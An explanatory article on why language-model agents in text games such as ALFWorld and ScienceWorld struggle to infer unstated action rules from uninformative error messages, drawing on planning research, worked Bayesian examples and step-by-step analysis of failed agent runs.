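# Why language-model agents fail to infer hidden rules from uninformative error messages

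## How an agent meets a rule it has not been told

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to take actions as well as write answers. The model chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again, until it finishes the task or runs out of steps. The agent's environment is whatever carries out the actions and sends back the results, such as a game, a search tool or a company's booking software. The people who build an environment rarely write down all of its rules for the agent. A hidden rule is a regularity that the agent isn't told about and has to infer from the results of its own actions. Some papers call it an "implicit rule".

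An agent often encounters a hidden rule by breaking it. Some environments then send an informative error message, which gives the cause ("This chest is locked!"). Others send a generic message, which reports only that the action failed or had no effect. *Test-Time Deep Thinking to Explore Implicit Rules* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that receive "Nothing happened", fall into loops of trial and error, and fail the task. In the standard example, which comes from a household game, an agent holding a towel tries to pick up a cloth, fails, and never learns why.

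### The loop of action and reply

At each step *t* the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, which in a text environment is a line or two of writing, and produces an action *a*ₜ. The model's working memory is the text in front of it, so the program usually feeds the record of the run back in at every step. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, call this record the context:

*c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ)

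The agent chooses each action according to a policy, π(*a*ₜ | *c*ₜ), which gives the probability of each possible action *a*ₜ given the record so far, *c*ₜ. The full record of one run is its trajectory.

ReAct, the format Yao and colleagues introduced, lets the model write a short thought before it acts. The thought is formally an action, but it doesn't change the environment and gets no response from it. It is only added to the context, where the model can use it in later choices. An agent that needs a cloth might write that cloths tend to lie near sinks, and then send the command `go to sinkbasin 1`. In the paper's household tasks, the model decided when to write a thought and did so only occasionally. Many later agents must write one at every step.

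The thoughts seemed to help a great deal. Google's PaLM-540B completed 71% of the household tasks when prompted with the best set of worked examples that included thoughts, and 45% with the best set that left them out. The reason is disputed. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks, rather than to mixing thoughts with actions. The format is useful for studying hidden rules either way, because a thought written just after a failure is often the only evidence of what the agent took the cause to be.

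### ALFWorld

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built the household game, ALFWorld, by combining TextWorld, an engine for text games, with ALFRED, a collection of chores for a simulated robot. Each game opens with a goal and a list of the "receptacles" in a room (drawers, countertops, a fridge, a sink). There are six types of goal: put an object somewhere; examine an object under a lamp; clean, heat or cool an object and then put it somewhere; or put two objects of the same kind in the same place. ALFWorld has 3,553 training games, and 134 test games set in rooms that do not appear in the training games.

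The agent acts by typing commands that fit fixed templates:

- `go to`, `open` and `close`, each with a receptacle
- `take` an object `from` a receptacle, and `put` it `in/on` one
- `clean`, `heat` or `cool` an object `with` a receptacle
- `use` a lamp, `examine` a thing, and `inventory`, which lists what the agent is carrying

The project's web page, *Aligning Text and Embodied Environments for Interactive Learning*, shows a run of only four commands: go to a desk, take an alarm clock from it, go to a side table, and use the lamp there. The game then reports a win.

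*PACE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which the agent must go to a receptacle before it can do anything with it, and can carry only one object at a time. When the game does not accept a command, it replies "Nothing happens." Such a rejected action uses up a step but changes nothing else. Shridhar and colleagues ended a training game after 50 steps, *LifeMem* (2026) allows 20, and Li and colleagues set a ceiling of 150. None of these limits lets an agent try every command. Li and colleagues counted 5,698 commands that are accepted at some point across the training games.

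Shridhar and colleagues, who designed the game, noted that its generic message after a failed action contains no useful feedback, so an agent that always picks its most probable command tends to repeat the same wrong one. They added a search procedure to their own agent, BUTLER, which responded to a rejected action by trying the five best-ranked candidate commands in order until one worked. In rooms familiar from training, BUTLER completed 40% of tasks with this procedure and 19% without it. With the procedure, the agent can recover from a rejected action without inferring why it was rejected.

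### A towel, a cloth and one reply

Here is an invented six-step run. The goal is to put a clean cloth on the countertop, but the agent starts with a towel. The last column gives a fact about the game that the replies after steps 3 and 4 omit.

| Step | Action | Reply | In hand afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `take towel 1 from towelholder 1` | You pick up the towel 1 from the towelholder 1. | towel 1 |
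| 2 | `go to countertop 1` | You arrive at countertop 1. On it, you see a cloth 1. | towel 1 |
| 3 | `take cloth 1 from countertop 1` | Nothing happens. | towel 1 |
| 4 | `take cloth 1 from countertop 1` | Nothing happens. | towel 1 |
| 5 | `put towel 1 in/on countertop 1` | You put the towel 1 on the countertop 1. | nothing |
| 6 | `take cloth 1 from countertop 1` | You pick up the cloth 1 from the countertop 1. | cloth 1 |

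Steps 3, 4 and 6 are the same command at the same place, but it works only at step 6, once the hand is empty. An empty hand is a precondition of the pickup, meaning a condition that must be true before the action can work. This agent got step 5 right through luck or reasoning. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) includes a real attempt that began the same way and failed.

A full hand is one of several things that could have produced the reply at step 3. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on planning, writes out rules matched one-to-one to ALFWorld's actions, and its rule for taking an object has five preconditions. Break any of them and the pickup fails:

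- The object is of a kind that the agent can pick up.
- The agent is at the receptacle.
- The object is there too.
- The agent's hand is empty.
- The receptacle is open, if it is the kind that opens.

Other commands can fail for other reasons. Cleaning fails if the agent is not holding the object, or if the receptacle is not one for cleaning. Li and colleagues describe agents that try to open a cabinet that is already open or has no door. A misspelled name or bad grammar also produces "Nothing happens," and so can the wrong form of a command, since the forms vary between setups. The prompt in *LifeMem* states that the command for placing an object is always `move … to …`, while the one in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) lists the older `put`. An agent that has learned the wrong form can get the same reply even when it is right about everything in the room.

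### What the agent cannot see

The usual formal description of such a game is a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of acting without a full view of the situation. Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, define its parts for text games. Three of them matter here (the rest cover the available words, the possible replies and the reward):

- **The state**, *s*ₜ, is the complete internal condition of the game at step *t*: where everything is, what is open, what the player holds.
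- **The transition function**, *T*(*s*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ, *a*ₜ), gives the probability that action *a*ₜ turns state *s*ₜ into state *s*ₜ₊₁. TextWorld has no dice in it, so each state and action lead to exactly one next state.
- **The observation function**, *O*(*o*ₜ₊₁ | *s*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ), gives the probability of each reply, given the new state and the action just taken. In effect it selects what the game shows the agent.

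ALFWorld stores the state as a list of facts. Before step 3 of the invented run the list includes these:

at(agent, countertop 1), on(cloth 1, countertop 1), holds(agent, towel 1)

The rule for taking an object tests whether every condition on that list holds. Let pre(*s*, *a*) mean that all the preconditions of action *a* hold in state *s*. If pre(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) is true, the transition function moves the cloth into the hand and the reply describes the pickup. If it is false, then *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ and the reply is "Nothing happens." (Strictly, the state must also record whether the last command took effect, because an open drawer looks the same after a successful `open` and after a redundant one.) The resulting state and reply are therefore the same no matter which of the five preconditions fail, or how many.

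An agent may not know part of the state, such as what is in a drawer it has not opened. This is the usual meaning of "partially observable", and the textbook remedy is to keep a probability for each possible state and update it after every reply. But the update requires the transition function *T* and the observation function *O*, and an agent facing a hidden rule also lacks part of *T*.

In the towel run, the missing piece is entirely of this kind. The reply at step 1 already showed that the agent was holding the towel, and `inventory` would confirm it in one step. The agent has every fact it needs about the room but doesn't know that it must be holding nothing to pick something up. Common sense is a poor substitute for this rule, because a person with a towel in one hand can pick up a cloth with the other. The agent can do the same in VirtualHome, another household simulator, where the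 rules given in *SCOPE* let it grab an object as long as either hand is free.

Text games can give more informative replies than this. Côté and colleagues illustrate the observation function with a player who tries to open a chest and learns that it is locked. ALFWorld could likewise report that the agent's hand is full.

An experimenter can also state the rule in the prompt. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) tells the agent that it can carry at most one movable object. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) presents the game as a set of software calls, with documentation that tells the agent to put one object down before taking another. The standard prompt in *Cortex* (2026) explains that "Nothing happened" means the previous action was invalid and advises the agent to try more options, but it does not explain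 why an action might be invalid.

*Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* runs the game in two versions, one of which lists the currently admissible actions at every step. When the agent is holding a towel, `take cloth 1 from countertop 1` should be missing from that list, so the agent need never trigger the error message. These prompts make ALFWorld scores hard to compare as measures of rule inference, because a high score is no evidence that an agent can infer a rule if its prompt states the rule or lists the legal moves.

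### Three ways to fail

After reading "Nothing happens." at step 3, the agent can fail the task in three ways, each of which needs a different repair.

The agent may not notice that the action failed. Its next thought is that it now has the cloth and should wash it, so it walks to the sink still holding the towel. It has misread the reply before trying to infer any rule from it. Yao and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent without thoughts misses the information in its context that a sink contains no pepper shaker and keeps issuing commands that assume there is one.

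The agent may notice the failure but blame the wrong cause. It might decide that the cloth is fixed in place, or that the name is wrong, and go looking for another cloth. That is a reasonable guess given the possible causes listed above, but it uses up steps. Every later pickup will also fail in the same way while the agent is still holding the towel, which can make the wrong theory look more and more likely.

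Or the agent may write down the cause and not act on it. For example, it writes in its thought that it must free its hand first, then issues the command `take cloth 1 from countertop 1`. Telling this agent the rule would add nothing, since the rule is already in its context.

These cases often cannot be told apart by the agent's actions alone. The agent might have repeated its command at step 4 because it missed the reply, because it suspected a temporary glitch, or because it identified its full hand as the problem and carried on regardless. The way the program generates text might also cause repetition. On question-answering tasks, Yao and colleagues found that ReAct agents often repeated their earlier thoughts and actions. They counted this as a reasoning error, but suspected that the cause might be greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable next word. If they were right,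 some loops reflect the decoding method more than any belief about towels. A count of repeated commands shows that an agent is stuck, but finding out why requires reading its thoughts, or changing one thing in the set-up and running the game again.

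## What can be inferred from a message that gives no reason

An agent that reads "Nothing happens." learns only that the action does not work in the game's current state. How much it can infer from that depends on what else it has seen. Researchers in automated planning study this problem as action-model learning, which means working out from experience what each action requires and changes. Like the agent with the towel, many of their programs find out whether an action succeeded but not why.

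### What a success and a failure rule out

Suppose that an action works only when several conditions hold at once, and that the agent has a list of candidate conditions, some of them real requirements and some not. After a success, the agent can strike off every candidate that was false at the time, because the action worked without it. After a failure, it knows only that at least one of the false candidates is a real requirement. Let *R* be the set of real requirements and *F* the set of candidates that were false when the agent acted:

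- A success means that *R* and *F* have no members in common.
- A failure means that *R* and *F* have at least one member in common.

If *k* candidate conditions were false when an action failed, there are 2ᵏ − 1 possible explanations, because any combination of one or more of them could have caused the failure.

Suppose the agent with the towel is considering three possible conditions for picking up the cloth, all unmet when it tried: its hand must be empty, it must examine the object first, and the lamp must be on. The failure has seven possible explanations, because the rule could include any one of these conditions, any two, or all three. But at the start of the run, the agent picked up the towel without examining it and with the lamp off. That success rules out two of the conditions, leaving only the empty hand. With this short list, one earlier success and one generic message are enough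 to identify the rule.

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (Aineto and Scala, 2024) turns this logic into a procedure that tracks every rule consistent with the record by storing only the most pessimistic and most optimistic ones. The pessimistic rule requires everything that was true in every success so far, so an agent that follows it never makes an invalid move but passes up many valid ones. The optimistic rules require only enough to account for the failures. There is always a single pessimistic rule, which a success can shorten, but a failure can split an optimistic rule into several alternatives, one for each condition that might explain the failure. When the pessimistic and optimistic rules are the same, the agent has found the exact rule. In tests on four planning domains, the optimistic model was generally more accurate early on, and the pessimistic one overtook it as examples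 accumulated.

Failures are especially weak evidence about what is safe to do. Mordoch, Benyamin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Online Learning of Numeric Action Models for Planning* that when an action's numerical requirements are linear inequalities, such as having enough fuel, only successes enlarge the set of situations in which an agent can be certain the action will work.

### A worked example with probabilities

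An agent seldom has a complete list of possible explanations, so it usually has to weigh them instead of eliminating them. For example, using invented numbers, an agent holding a towel might consider two possibilities. The first, to which it gives a prior probability of 0.3, is that a full hand blocks every pickup and nothing else does. The second is that there is no such rule and each object is independently fixed in place with probability 0.1.

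If the rule is real, the pickup is certain to fail. If it isn't, the pickup fails with probability 0.1. By Bayes' theorem, one failure gives:

P(rule | one failure) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

After failures on *n* different objects, the probability of the rule is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1ⁿ). The table also shows an agent that starts with a much lower probability for the rule.

| Evidence so far | Rule starts at 0.3 | Rule starts at 0.01 |
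|---|---|---|
| One failed pickup | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| The same pickup fails again | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| A second object also fails | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| A third object also fails | 0.998 | 0.91 |

Repeating the same pickup doesn't help distinguish between the two explanations, because the game is deterministic. A cloth that was fixed in place is still fixed, so the second attempt is certain to fail under either explanation.

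The starting probability given to the rule matters a good deal. Everyday experience with two hands counts against the rule, so an agent that relies on common sense may well start nearer to 0.01 than to 0.3. Such an agent could reasonably blame the cloth after one failure, but it should have abandoned that explanation by the third object.

### Causes that block every pickup

The probability rises this fast only because the alternative involves a separate cause for each failure, and it would be a strange coincidence for all three objects to be fixed in place. Any other cause that blocks every pickup would explain the failures as well as the full hand does.

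Two such causes are that the agent may be using the wrong form of the command, or that the game may allow only one pickup. If these have priors of 0.1 and 0.05, the full-hand rule keeps its prior of 0.3, and the remaining 0.55 goes to objects being independently fixed, then no number of failed pickups can raise the probability of the full-hand rule above 0.3 / 0.45, or about 0.67. All three common causes predict every failure, so the failures cannot distinguish between them.

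Other evidence can raise the ceiling. The agent picked up the towel with the same form of command, so the form is not at fault, and the ceiling rises to 0.3 / 0.35, about 0.86. That success doesn't count against "one pickup per game", since the towel would have been the one pickup allowed. To rule out that explanation, the agent has to put the towel down and try the cloth again. If it picks up the cloth, the game evidently allows a second pickup.

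Even then the agent does not know the full rule. The rule might require an empty hand, or it might only forbid holding a towel. Trying another pickup while holding something else would help to settle which, but an agent that only needs a clean cloth has no reason to try.

### Missing information and unused information

This gives a way to sort an agent's failures. If nobody has told the agent the rule, the first rejected pickup is due to missing information. Its record contains no evidence that a full hand matters, and trying the action is a sensible way to learn.

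If an agent knows that a game is deterministic and repeats a failed attempt exactly, it has ignored information it already had, because every explanation of the first failure implies that the second attempt will fail too. The same is true if it blames the command form after using that form successfully, or forgets what a previous test showed.

If the agent tries to pick up other objects while still holding the towel, the first attempt is informative. After several failures, the only plausible explanations left are ones that block every pickup, and another failure doesn't help the agent distinguish between them. The agent still lacks information, but it can get what it needs with two commands, `put` and `take`.

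If the lamp is on throughout every game, no experiment can show whether pickups require it. For the same reason, OLAM, the learning program that Lamanna, Saetti and colleagues (2021) describe in *Online Learning of Action Models for PDDL Planning*, learned a few unnecessary preconditions, which were facts that held in every state it could reach. Mordoch and colleagues' program made a related mistake about effects in a Minecraft crafting task. It had crafted sticks only when it had none, so it concluded that crafting sets the number of sticks to four, when it actually adds four.

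### Choosing an informative test

A good test is one for which the surviving explanations predict different outcomes. *Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduces OHCAM, a program that measures how much such predictions differ. It gives each hypothesis a weight, adds up the weights behind each predicted outcome of an action, and computes the entropy of the result. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and for a yes-or-no outcome it peaks at 1 bit when both answers are equally likely.

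Return to the simple two-way example after one failed pickup, when the full-hand rule stands at 0.81. The agent has three obvious options:

- Repeat the pickup. Failure is certain, so the test is worth 0 bits.
- Try another object with the towel still in hand. Failure has a probability of 0.83, so the test is worth about 0.66 bits.
- Put the towel down and try the cloth again. Success has a probability of 0.81, so the test is worth about 0.70 bits.

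The last two score almost the same, but putting the towel down shows, whatever the result, whether the hand or the cloth caused the failure. If it was the hand, the agent also ends up holding the cloth it needs.

OLAM uses a simpler method. For each failure, it stores the set of conditions that were false, at least one of which must be a real precondition, and it doesn't try the action again when the same set is false. This record would prevent the agent with the towel from repeating its command. OLAM then plans a route to a state where some action could provide new information. Across 23 planning domains, Lamanna and colleagues compared the learned rules with the true ones on precision (the share of learned preconditions and effects that are real) and recall (the share of real ones that the program learned). OLAM averaged more than 0.9 on both measures. A version that explored at random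 averaged 0.45 on precision and 0.63 on recall.

After only 100 actions in each of six domains, OHCAM had learned rules good enough to solve at least 96% of new tasks in five domains and 70% in the sixth. Other learning programs solved more tasks when trained on the actions OHCAM had chosen than when trained on random ones.

Choosing informative tests doesn't always help. After a plan failed, Mordoch and colleagues' program explored either at random or with a preference for actions whose outcome it could not predict from what it already knew. In a Minecraft task about making a pogo stick, the share of problems solved during training rose from 0.24 with random exploration to 0.75 with informative tests. In a sailing domain, it rose from 0.30 to 0.67. But in Rovers, a planetary exploration domain, it fell from 0.67 to 0.56 because random exploration covered more of the environment. A program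 that focuses on uncertainties it has already identified may be slow to discover others.

### How many failures learning can take

Even an ideal learner may need a very large number of attempts. Walsh and Littman (2008), in *Efficient Learning of Action Schemas and Web-Service Descriptions*, showed that no method can efficiently learn unrestricted rules of this kind from raw experience alone. (The rules are in STRIPS, a standard planning language that lists each action's preconditions and effects.)

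Suppose a lock has ten switches and opens at only one of the 1,024 possible settings. Finding that setting is the hard part for an agent. Every wrong setting produces the same failure, whether one switch is wrong or all ten are, so the agent can't tell when it is getting closer. Once the lock has opened, the agent can start from the working setting and flip one switch at a time. Each failure then has only one possible cause, so ten more attempts show which switches matter.

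Walsh and Littman found two ways around the problem. One is to limit the number of preconditions. If only two of the ten switches matter, a random setting opens the lock one time in four. The other is to have a teacher demonstrate a solution on request, which gives the learner the success it could not find alone. ALFWorld's rule for taking an object has only five preconditions, and a typical agent meets several of them without trying, so the towel problem is much closer to the lock where two switches matter than to the one where all ten do.

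*Efficient Learning of Action Models for Planning* (Mehta, Tadepalli and Fern, 2011) gives general conditions under which the number of failed plans grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The learner starts with an optimistic model that includes every outcome experience has not yet excluded, and it plans as if it could choose among them. When an action turns out differently than planned, the learner deletes the outcomes that didn't happen. It can therefore make only as many mistakes as there are times the model can shrink, so the guarantee holds for kinds of rules where that number is small. The learner doesn't need a complete model, and Mehta and colleagues compare it to a driver who knows one route to each destination but not the rest of the map.

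In *Learning Partially Observable Deterministic Action Models* (2008), Amir and Chang gave a method that handles failed actions in polynomial time, provided that actions are deterministic and have no conditional effects. Such a method can quickly draw the right conclusions from the failures it is given, but it doesn't reduce the number of failed attempts needed.

### Where the simple model breaks

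In the worked example, the agent learned nothing from repeating a pickup. Suppose instead that no object is ever fixed in place, but that each attempt has a 0.1 chance of slipping if there is no full-hand rule. A second failure with the same cloth then raises the probability of the rule from 0.81 to 0.98, just as a failure with a different object did before. Retrying is therefore reasonable in an environment where actions sometimes fail at random, but wasteful in ALFWorld.

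Noise is also dangerous for strict elimination. Jewett and colleagues point out that one mistaken observation can remove the true rule for good. Aineto and Scala's procedure can at least detect some of these errors, because contradictory evidence may leave it with no consistent rule at all. OHCAM avoids the problem by never eliminating a hypothesis outright. It scores each one as follows, where *c* is the number of conditions in the rule and *e* the number of wrong predictions:

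score = *c* log α + *e* log ε

Both α and ε lie between 0 and 1, so each extra condition and each error lowers the score. With 10% noise and a larger budget of 250 actions, OHCAM's preference for simple rules was enough to keep it from learning false effects. The programs it was compared with got worse quickly as noise increased.

An action can fail for several reasons at once. Suppose an agent holding a towel tries to pick up a cloth that is in a closed drawer, and fails. If it puts the towel down and fails again, the second failure is evidence only about the drawer. The agent can't conclude that the towel was irrelevant, because the closed drawer would have blocked the pickup either way.

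When a failure might be due to a yes-or-no condition, a numerical one or both, Mordoch and colleagues' program sets it aside as "temporarily unknown" until later evidence narrows the cause. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*, had their agent rule out every available action for obtaining an item before it revised its beliefs about the ingredients. They used a fixed procedure for this because language models asked to correct their own mistakes often repeated them.

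The reasoning above assumes that an action needs every one of its conditions. This is false in VirtualHome, where grabbing an object takes only one free hand. A successful grab with the left hand full rules out "left hand free" as a requirement, and one with the right hand full rules out "right hand free". If a grab then fails with both hands full, the agent may have no candidate left to explain the failure. It needs to consider a different kind of rule, such as "at least one hand free", because more data about the old candidates won't help.

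Irreversible actions can prevent an agent from isolating a cause, which often requires going back to an earlier situation and changing one thing. Mehta and colleagues' guarantee for self-directed exploration assumes that the agent can always get back to where it was. The warehouse puzzle Sokoban violates this assumption, because the player can push boxes but not pull them, and a box pushed into a corner stays there. *Differentiable Learning of Lifted Action Schemas for Classical Planning* (2026) describes a neural-network learner that failed to learn Sokoban perfectly in 8 of 10 runs when it got incomplete descriptions of the actions, and attributes the failures to dead ends. With an added action that undoes pushes, the learner got the rules right in every run, even though it had one more action to learn.

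When a mistake would be very harmful, an agent may have to avoid experiments altogether. The method in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) learns from recorded runs and produces only plans that are guaranteed to work. The number of runs it needs grows linearly with the potential size of the action model. Its drawback is the caution of the pessimistic rule, which leads the agent to reject actions that would have worked.

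Mordoch and colleagues let their program explore after a failed plan until it had taken 100 successful steps or made 50,000 failed attempts. An ALFWorld agent's step limit allows far fewer failures, so a test is worth making only if it uses fewer steps than the failures it is likely to prevent. Putting down the towel is worth trying because it adds only one command before the retry. Examining every object in the room to see whether that makes it easier to pick up would take too many steps.

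The planning programs also start with a vocabulary of possible conditions, and most of them have access to the complete state. A language-model agent has to think of possible conditions itself and reconstruct the state from the text of the run. However, it can use general knowledge to rank "my hand is full" among the likelier explanations before it runs any experiment. In a run of 50 steps, much depends on whether the right explanation is among the first few the agent considers.

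## Failed runs read step by step

Unlike a success rate, the log of a single run records which reply the agent got, what it thought the cause was and what it did next. The appendix of *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* prints five such logs, all produced by DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024. In three of them, the outcome depends on something the game did not explain. In one of these, an ALFWorld agent gets stuck holding a towel. The other two come from ScienceWorld, a text game in which an agent carries out simple science tasks by moving between rooms and handling objects.

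The agents in these runs could ask for a rollback, which returns the game and the agent's record to an earlier step. In separate calls, the same model reviewed each request, chose the step to return to, and wrote notes that the rollback did not erase.

The researchers deliberately looked for failed runs with repeated rollbacks, and they raised the step limits so that the cycles could play out. The towel run used 100 steps instead of the usual 50, and the failed ScienceWorld run used 150 instead of 100. They had 9 and 14 rollbacks, whereas DeepSeek-V3 averaged fewer than one per task in both games. The logs therefore can't show how often an agent gets stuck like this. The rollback counts also depend on the step limit, because an agent in a loop repeats itself until its steps run out. But the logs include what the model wrote at each stage, so a reader can trace how a wrong explanation spreads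 from one decision to the next.

### The towel run

The task was to put a clean cloth on the countertop, but the agent began by picking up a hand towel, which the game treats as a different kind of object. The mistake is easy to make because people also call a cloth a towel. For *ALFRED* (2019), the paper behind the household chores in ALFWorld, three people who described a video of a simulated robot washing a cloth called the cloth a rag, a red cloth and a pink towel. When Shridhar and colleagues tested their agent on goals written by people, those goals included the words "rag", "towel" and "washcloth", none of which appears in the goals that the game generates.

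These are the main steps of the first attempt. The log numbers its steps from 0, and the last column is a reconstruction.

| Step | Action | Reply | Probable cause of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `take handtowel 1 from handtowelholder 1` | You pick up the handtowel 1 from the handtowelholder 1. | – |
| 3 | `clean handtowel 1 with sinkbasin 1` | Nothing happens. | The game does not allow hand towels to be washed |
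| 6 | `take soapbar 1 from sinkbasin 1` | Nothing happens. | Full hand |
| 11 | `take cloth 3 from countertop 1` | Nothing happens. | Full hand |

The agent spent most of its other steps trying to take or examine the cloth, a spray bottle and another towel, and got "Nothing happens." every time. At step 11 it was standing in front of the cloth it needed. It only had to put the hand towel down on the countertop and repeat the command, but it never put the towel down during this attempt.

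At step 17 the agent asked for a rollback. The reviewer had noticed the failures but blamed the wrong causes, concluding that the sink could not clean things and that the soap was perhaps not "interactable".

The reviewer had evidence that pointed to the rule. Its prompt included a report on the agent's state, along with advice that when an action keeps having no effect, the most likely cause is an unmet precondition, very often something about that state. The agent had failed to pick up both a bar of soap at the sink and a cloth at the countertop, which hints at a common cause. The same form of command had worked at step 1, when the agent's hand was empty. The rule is also not hard for a language model to think of. In *Code Models are Zero-shot Precondition Reasoners* (2023), a model that predicted the preconditions of ALFWorld's commands included an empty inventory for `take`.

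In another of the five runs, the agent was supposed to put a soap bottle in the toilet but took a spray bottle there instead. The game replied that the agent had moved the spray bottle to the toilet, and at the next step the agent identified its mistake and asked for a rollback. The mix-up was much like the one with the towel, but this time the action had worked and the reply named the object.

### Two hidden rules behind one message

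*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* attributes the failures in the towel run to the agent's full hand. A full hand explains the failed pickups but not the failure to clean the towel, because an agent has to be holding an object to clean it.

The command almost certainly failed because the game does not count a hand towel as cleanable. *SCOPE* and *Learning adaptive planning representations with natural language guidance* (2023) both give planning rules for these chores in which "cleanable" is a property that an object may or may not have. The 2023 paper also lists cloths, towels and hand towels as three separate types, but it doesn't list which types are cleanable, so this conclusion rests on ruling out other explanations. The agent was holding the towel and standing at the sink, and its command had the right form, since agents in the same experiment used that form to clean things at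 sinks 80 times.

Two hidden rules had therefore produced the same message: hand towels can't be washed, and a pickup requires an empty hand. Documentation can easily cover one and omit the other. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents*, for example, documents the one-object limit, but its entry for cleaning lists only two requirements, that the agent is carrying the object and is at a basin. An agent that had read this would know to put the towel down before taking the cloth, but not why washing the towel had failed.

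The second rule makes the inference much harder than in the invented towel example. An agent that looks for a single cause behind all its failures will reject a full hand as the explanation, because it can't account for the first failure. The theory that the objects don't respond explains both the failed cleaning and the failed pickups. It is a poor theory, since the agent had just picked up one of the objects, but it involves only one cause, while the correct explanation involves two.

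It also makes the reviewer's first diagnosis more understandable. Something at the sink did prevent the cleaning, but the reviewer identified the sink as the cause instead of the towel. The agent could have settled both questions by putting down the towel, picking up the cloth and washing it. A successful pickup would have suggested that the full hand had been the problem, and a successful wash would have shown that the sink worked. Those steps would also have completed most of the task.

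### How the wrong cause spread

The diagnosis first affected which step the agent returned to. The selector sent it back to step 2, just before the walk to the sink, when it was already holding the towel. On the second rollback the selector chose step 2 again, and its stated reason was that this kept the towel available for other attempts at cleaning. Its shortlist also included step 1, when the agent's hand was still empty. Keeping the towel makes sense if the sink is the problem, but if the problem is that the agent's hand is full, every retry from step 2 starts with the same problem.

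Six of the nine rollbacks returned to step 2, but the wrong diagnosis doesn't explain all six. The selector's instructions were to prefer steps it had returned to less often, and it once justified choosing step 2 by claiming that step 2's count of 1 was lower than step 1's count of 0. A better error message from the game would not have prevented this misreading.

The diagnosis also went into the notes, where five of the seven entries stated that an item must be interactable before the agent can take it. Four of those five gave cloth 3, the object the task called for, as an example of a non-interactable item. Two of the entries were identical except for the order of the two objects they listed.

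The general statement in these notes gives almost no information, since "not interactable" can explain any failed pickup after the fact. The example is more harmful because it omits a condition: the agent couldn't take cloth 3 *while holding the towel*. A note with that condition would not have ruled out taking the cloth with an empty hand. One of the prompts for writing notes included an instruction to record such conditions, with a warning that a bare statement that something doesn't work would rule it out everywhere.

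The fourth rollback finally returned the agent to step 0, with an empty hand. From there it could have walked to the countertop and taken the cloth, but it went straight back to the towel holder, took the hand towel and tried to wash it.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* argues that the notes helped recreate the failure by discouraging the agent from trying the cloth. That is plausible, but the log can't establish it, because the agent had made the same opening moves on its first attempt, before it had any notes. The notes clearly failed to stop it from taking the towel. To find out whether they made things worse, the researchers would have to rerun the game from step 0 without the entries about the cloth.

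By the fifth and sixth rollbacks, the agent was repeatedly going to the sink and trying to wash the towel. It wrote that washing the towel had failed "as established in earlier attempts", then returned to step 2 and tried again. It had not worked out why the action failed, but it already knew enough to stop repeating it.

Over the whole run, the agent issued the same cleaning command 8 times and tried to take the cloth 5 times, without success. An ordinary agent might have repeated itself less because its failed attempts would have stayed in its record. In this run, each rollback deleted the most recent attempts and left only the notes.

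### A message that points to the wrong cause

Unlike the generic "Nothing happens.", the message in the battery run was misleading, because it suggested a cause and the cause was wrong.

The agent had to find a non-living thing, select it with the command `focus on`, and move it to an orange box in the bedroom. It found a battery in the workshop and focused on it. While still there, it typed `move battery to orange box in bedroom`. The game returned the message "No known action matches that input." The agent then went to the bedroom, leaving the battery behind, and tried `move battery to orange box` and `pick up battery`. It got the same message both times.

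The action failed because the battery was still in the workshop, but the agent wrote that it needed to find the correct syntax or another object to move. It successfully put a finger painting in the box instead, then began to doubt that the painting qualified. That doubt was its main reason for requesting the rollback that saved the run.

The rollback returned the agent to the workshop, where it typed `pick up battery` and the battery went into its inventory. It then carried the battery to the bedroom and completed the task. The same command had failed in the bedroom, so its wording was not the problem.

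The message may well be accurate from a programmer's point of view. If the game compares each command with the actions possible on objects within reach, a command involving a battery has no match in a room without one. But an agent that doesn't know this will naturally assume that an error about its "input" refers to its wording.

The harm can be expressed in terms of odds. For two possible causes, wording and location, Bayes' theorem gives:

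odds of wording after the message = odds of wording before × P(message | wording) / P(message | location)

If the game sends the same message in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the odds should not change. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent starts by thinking a mistake in location is three times as likely as one in wording. It also wrongly assumes that this message is ten times as likely after a mistake in wording as after one in location. The odds then become 10 to 3 in favour of wording, a probability of about 77%. If the message had been "Nothing happens.", the agent would still have favoured location by 3 to 1.

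So a misleading message can be worse than a generic one for an agent that believes it. It also leads the agent to run tests that can't correct the mistake. Every rewording of a command about the battery will fail in the bedroom, and each failure can look like another wrong phrase. The agent had found the battery on a table in the workshop, and it then saw that the bedroom table was empty. This was some evidence against the syntax theory, but the agent did not connect the two observations.

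The notes that survived the rollback included, twice and in nearly the same words, the rule that moving an object requires the correct syntax or method. The agent therefore completed the task with the wrong rule in its notes, so its success is not evidence that it had inferred the right one. The wrong rule may even have helped. On the second try, the agent picked up the battery before leaving the workshop, which it had not done the first time. A note about finding the correct "method" could have prompted the change, but it could also have been luck, and one run is not enough to tell.

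### Thirty-nine commands about a sheet of paper

The same message appears in the failed ScienceWorld run, in which the agent had to make red paper. The agent went to the workshop, picked up a recipe and read it: "To make red paper, you need to mix paper, red paint." The room also contained an object displayed as "A blank paper". The agent typed `pick up blank paper` and received the message that no known action matched its input.

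It spent much of the run on the name of the paper:

| Command | Times issued |
|---|---|
| `look at blank paper` | 14 |
| `pick up blank paper` | 12 |
| `look at A blank paper` | 10 |
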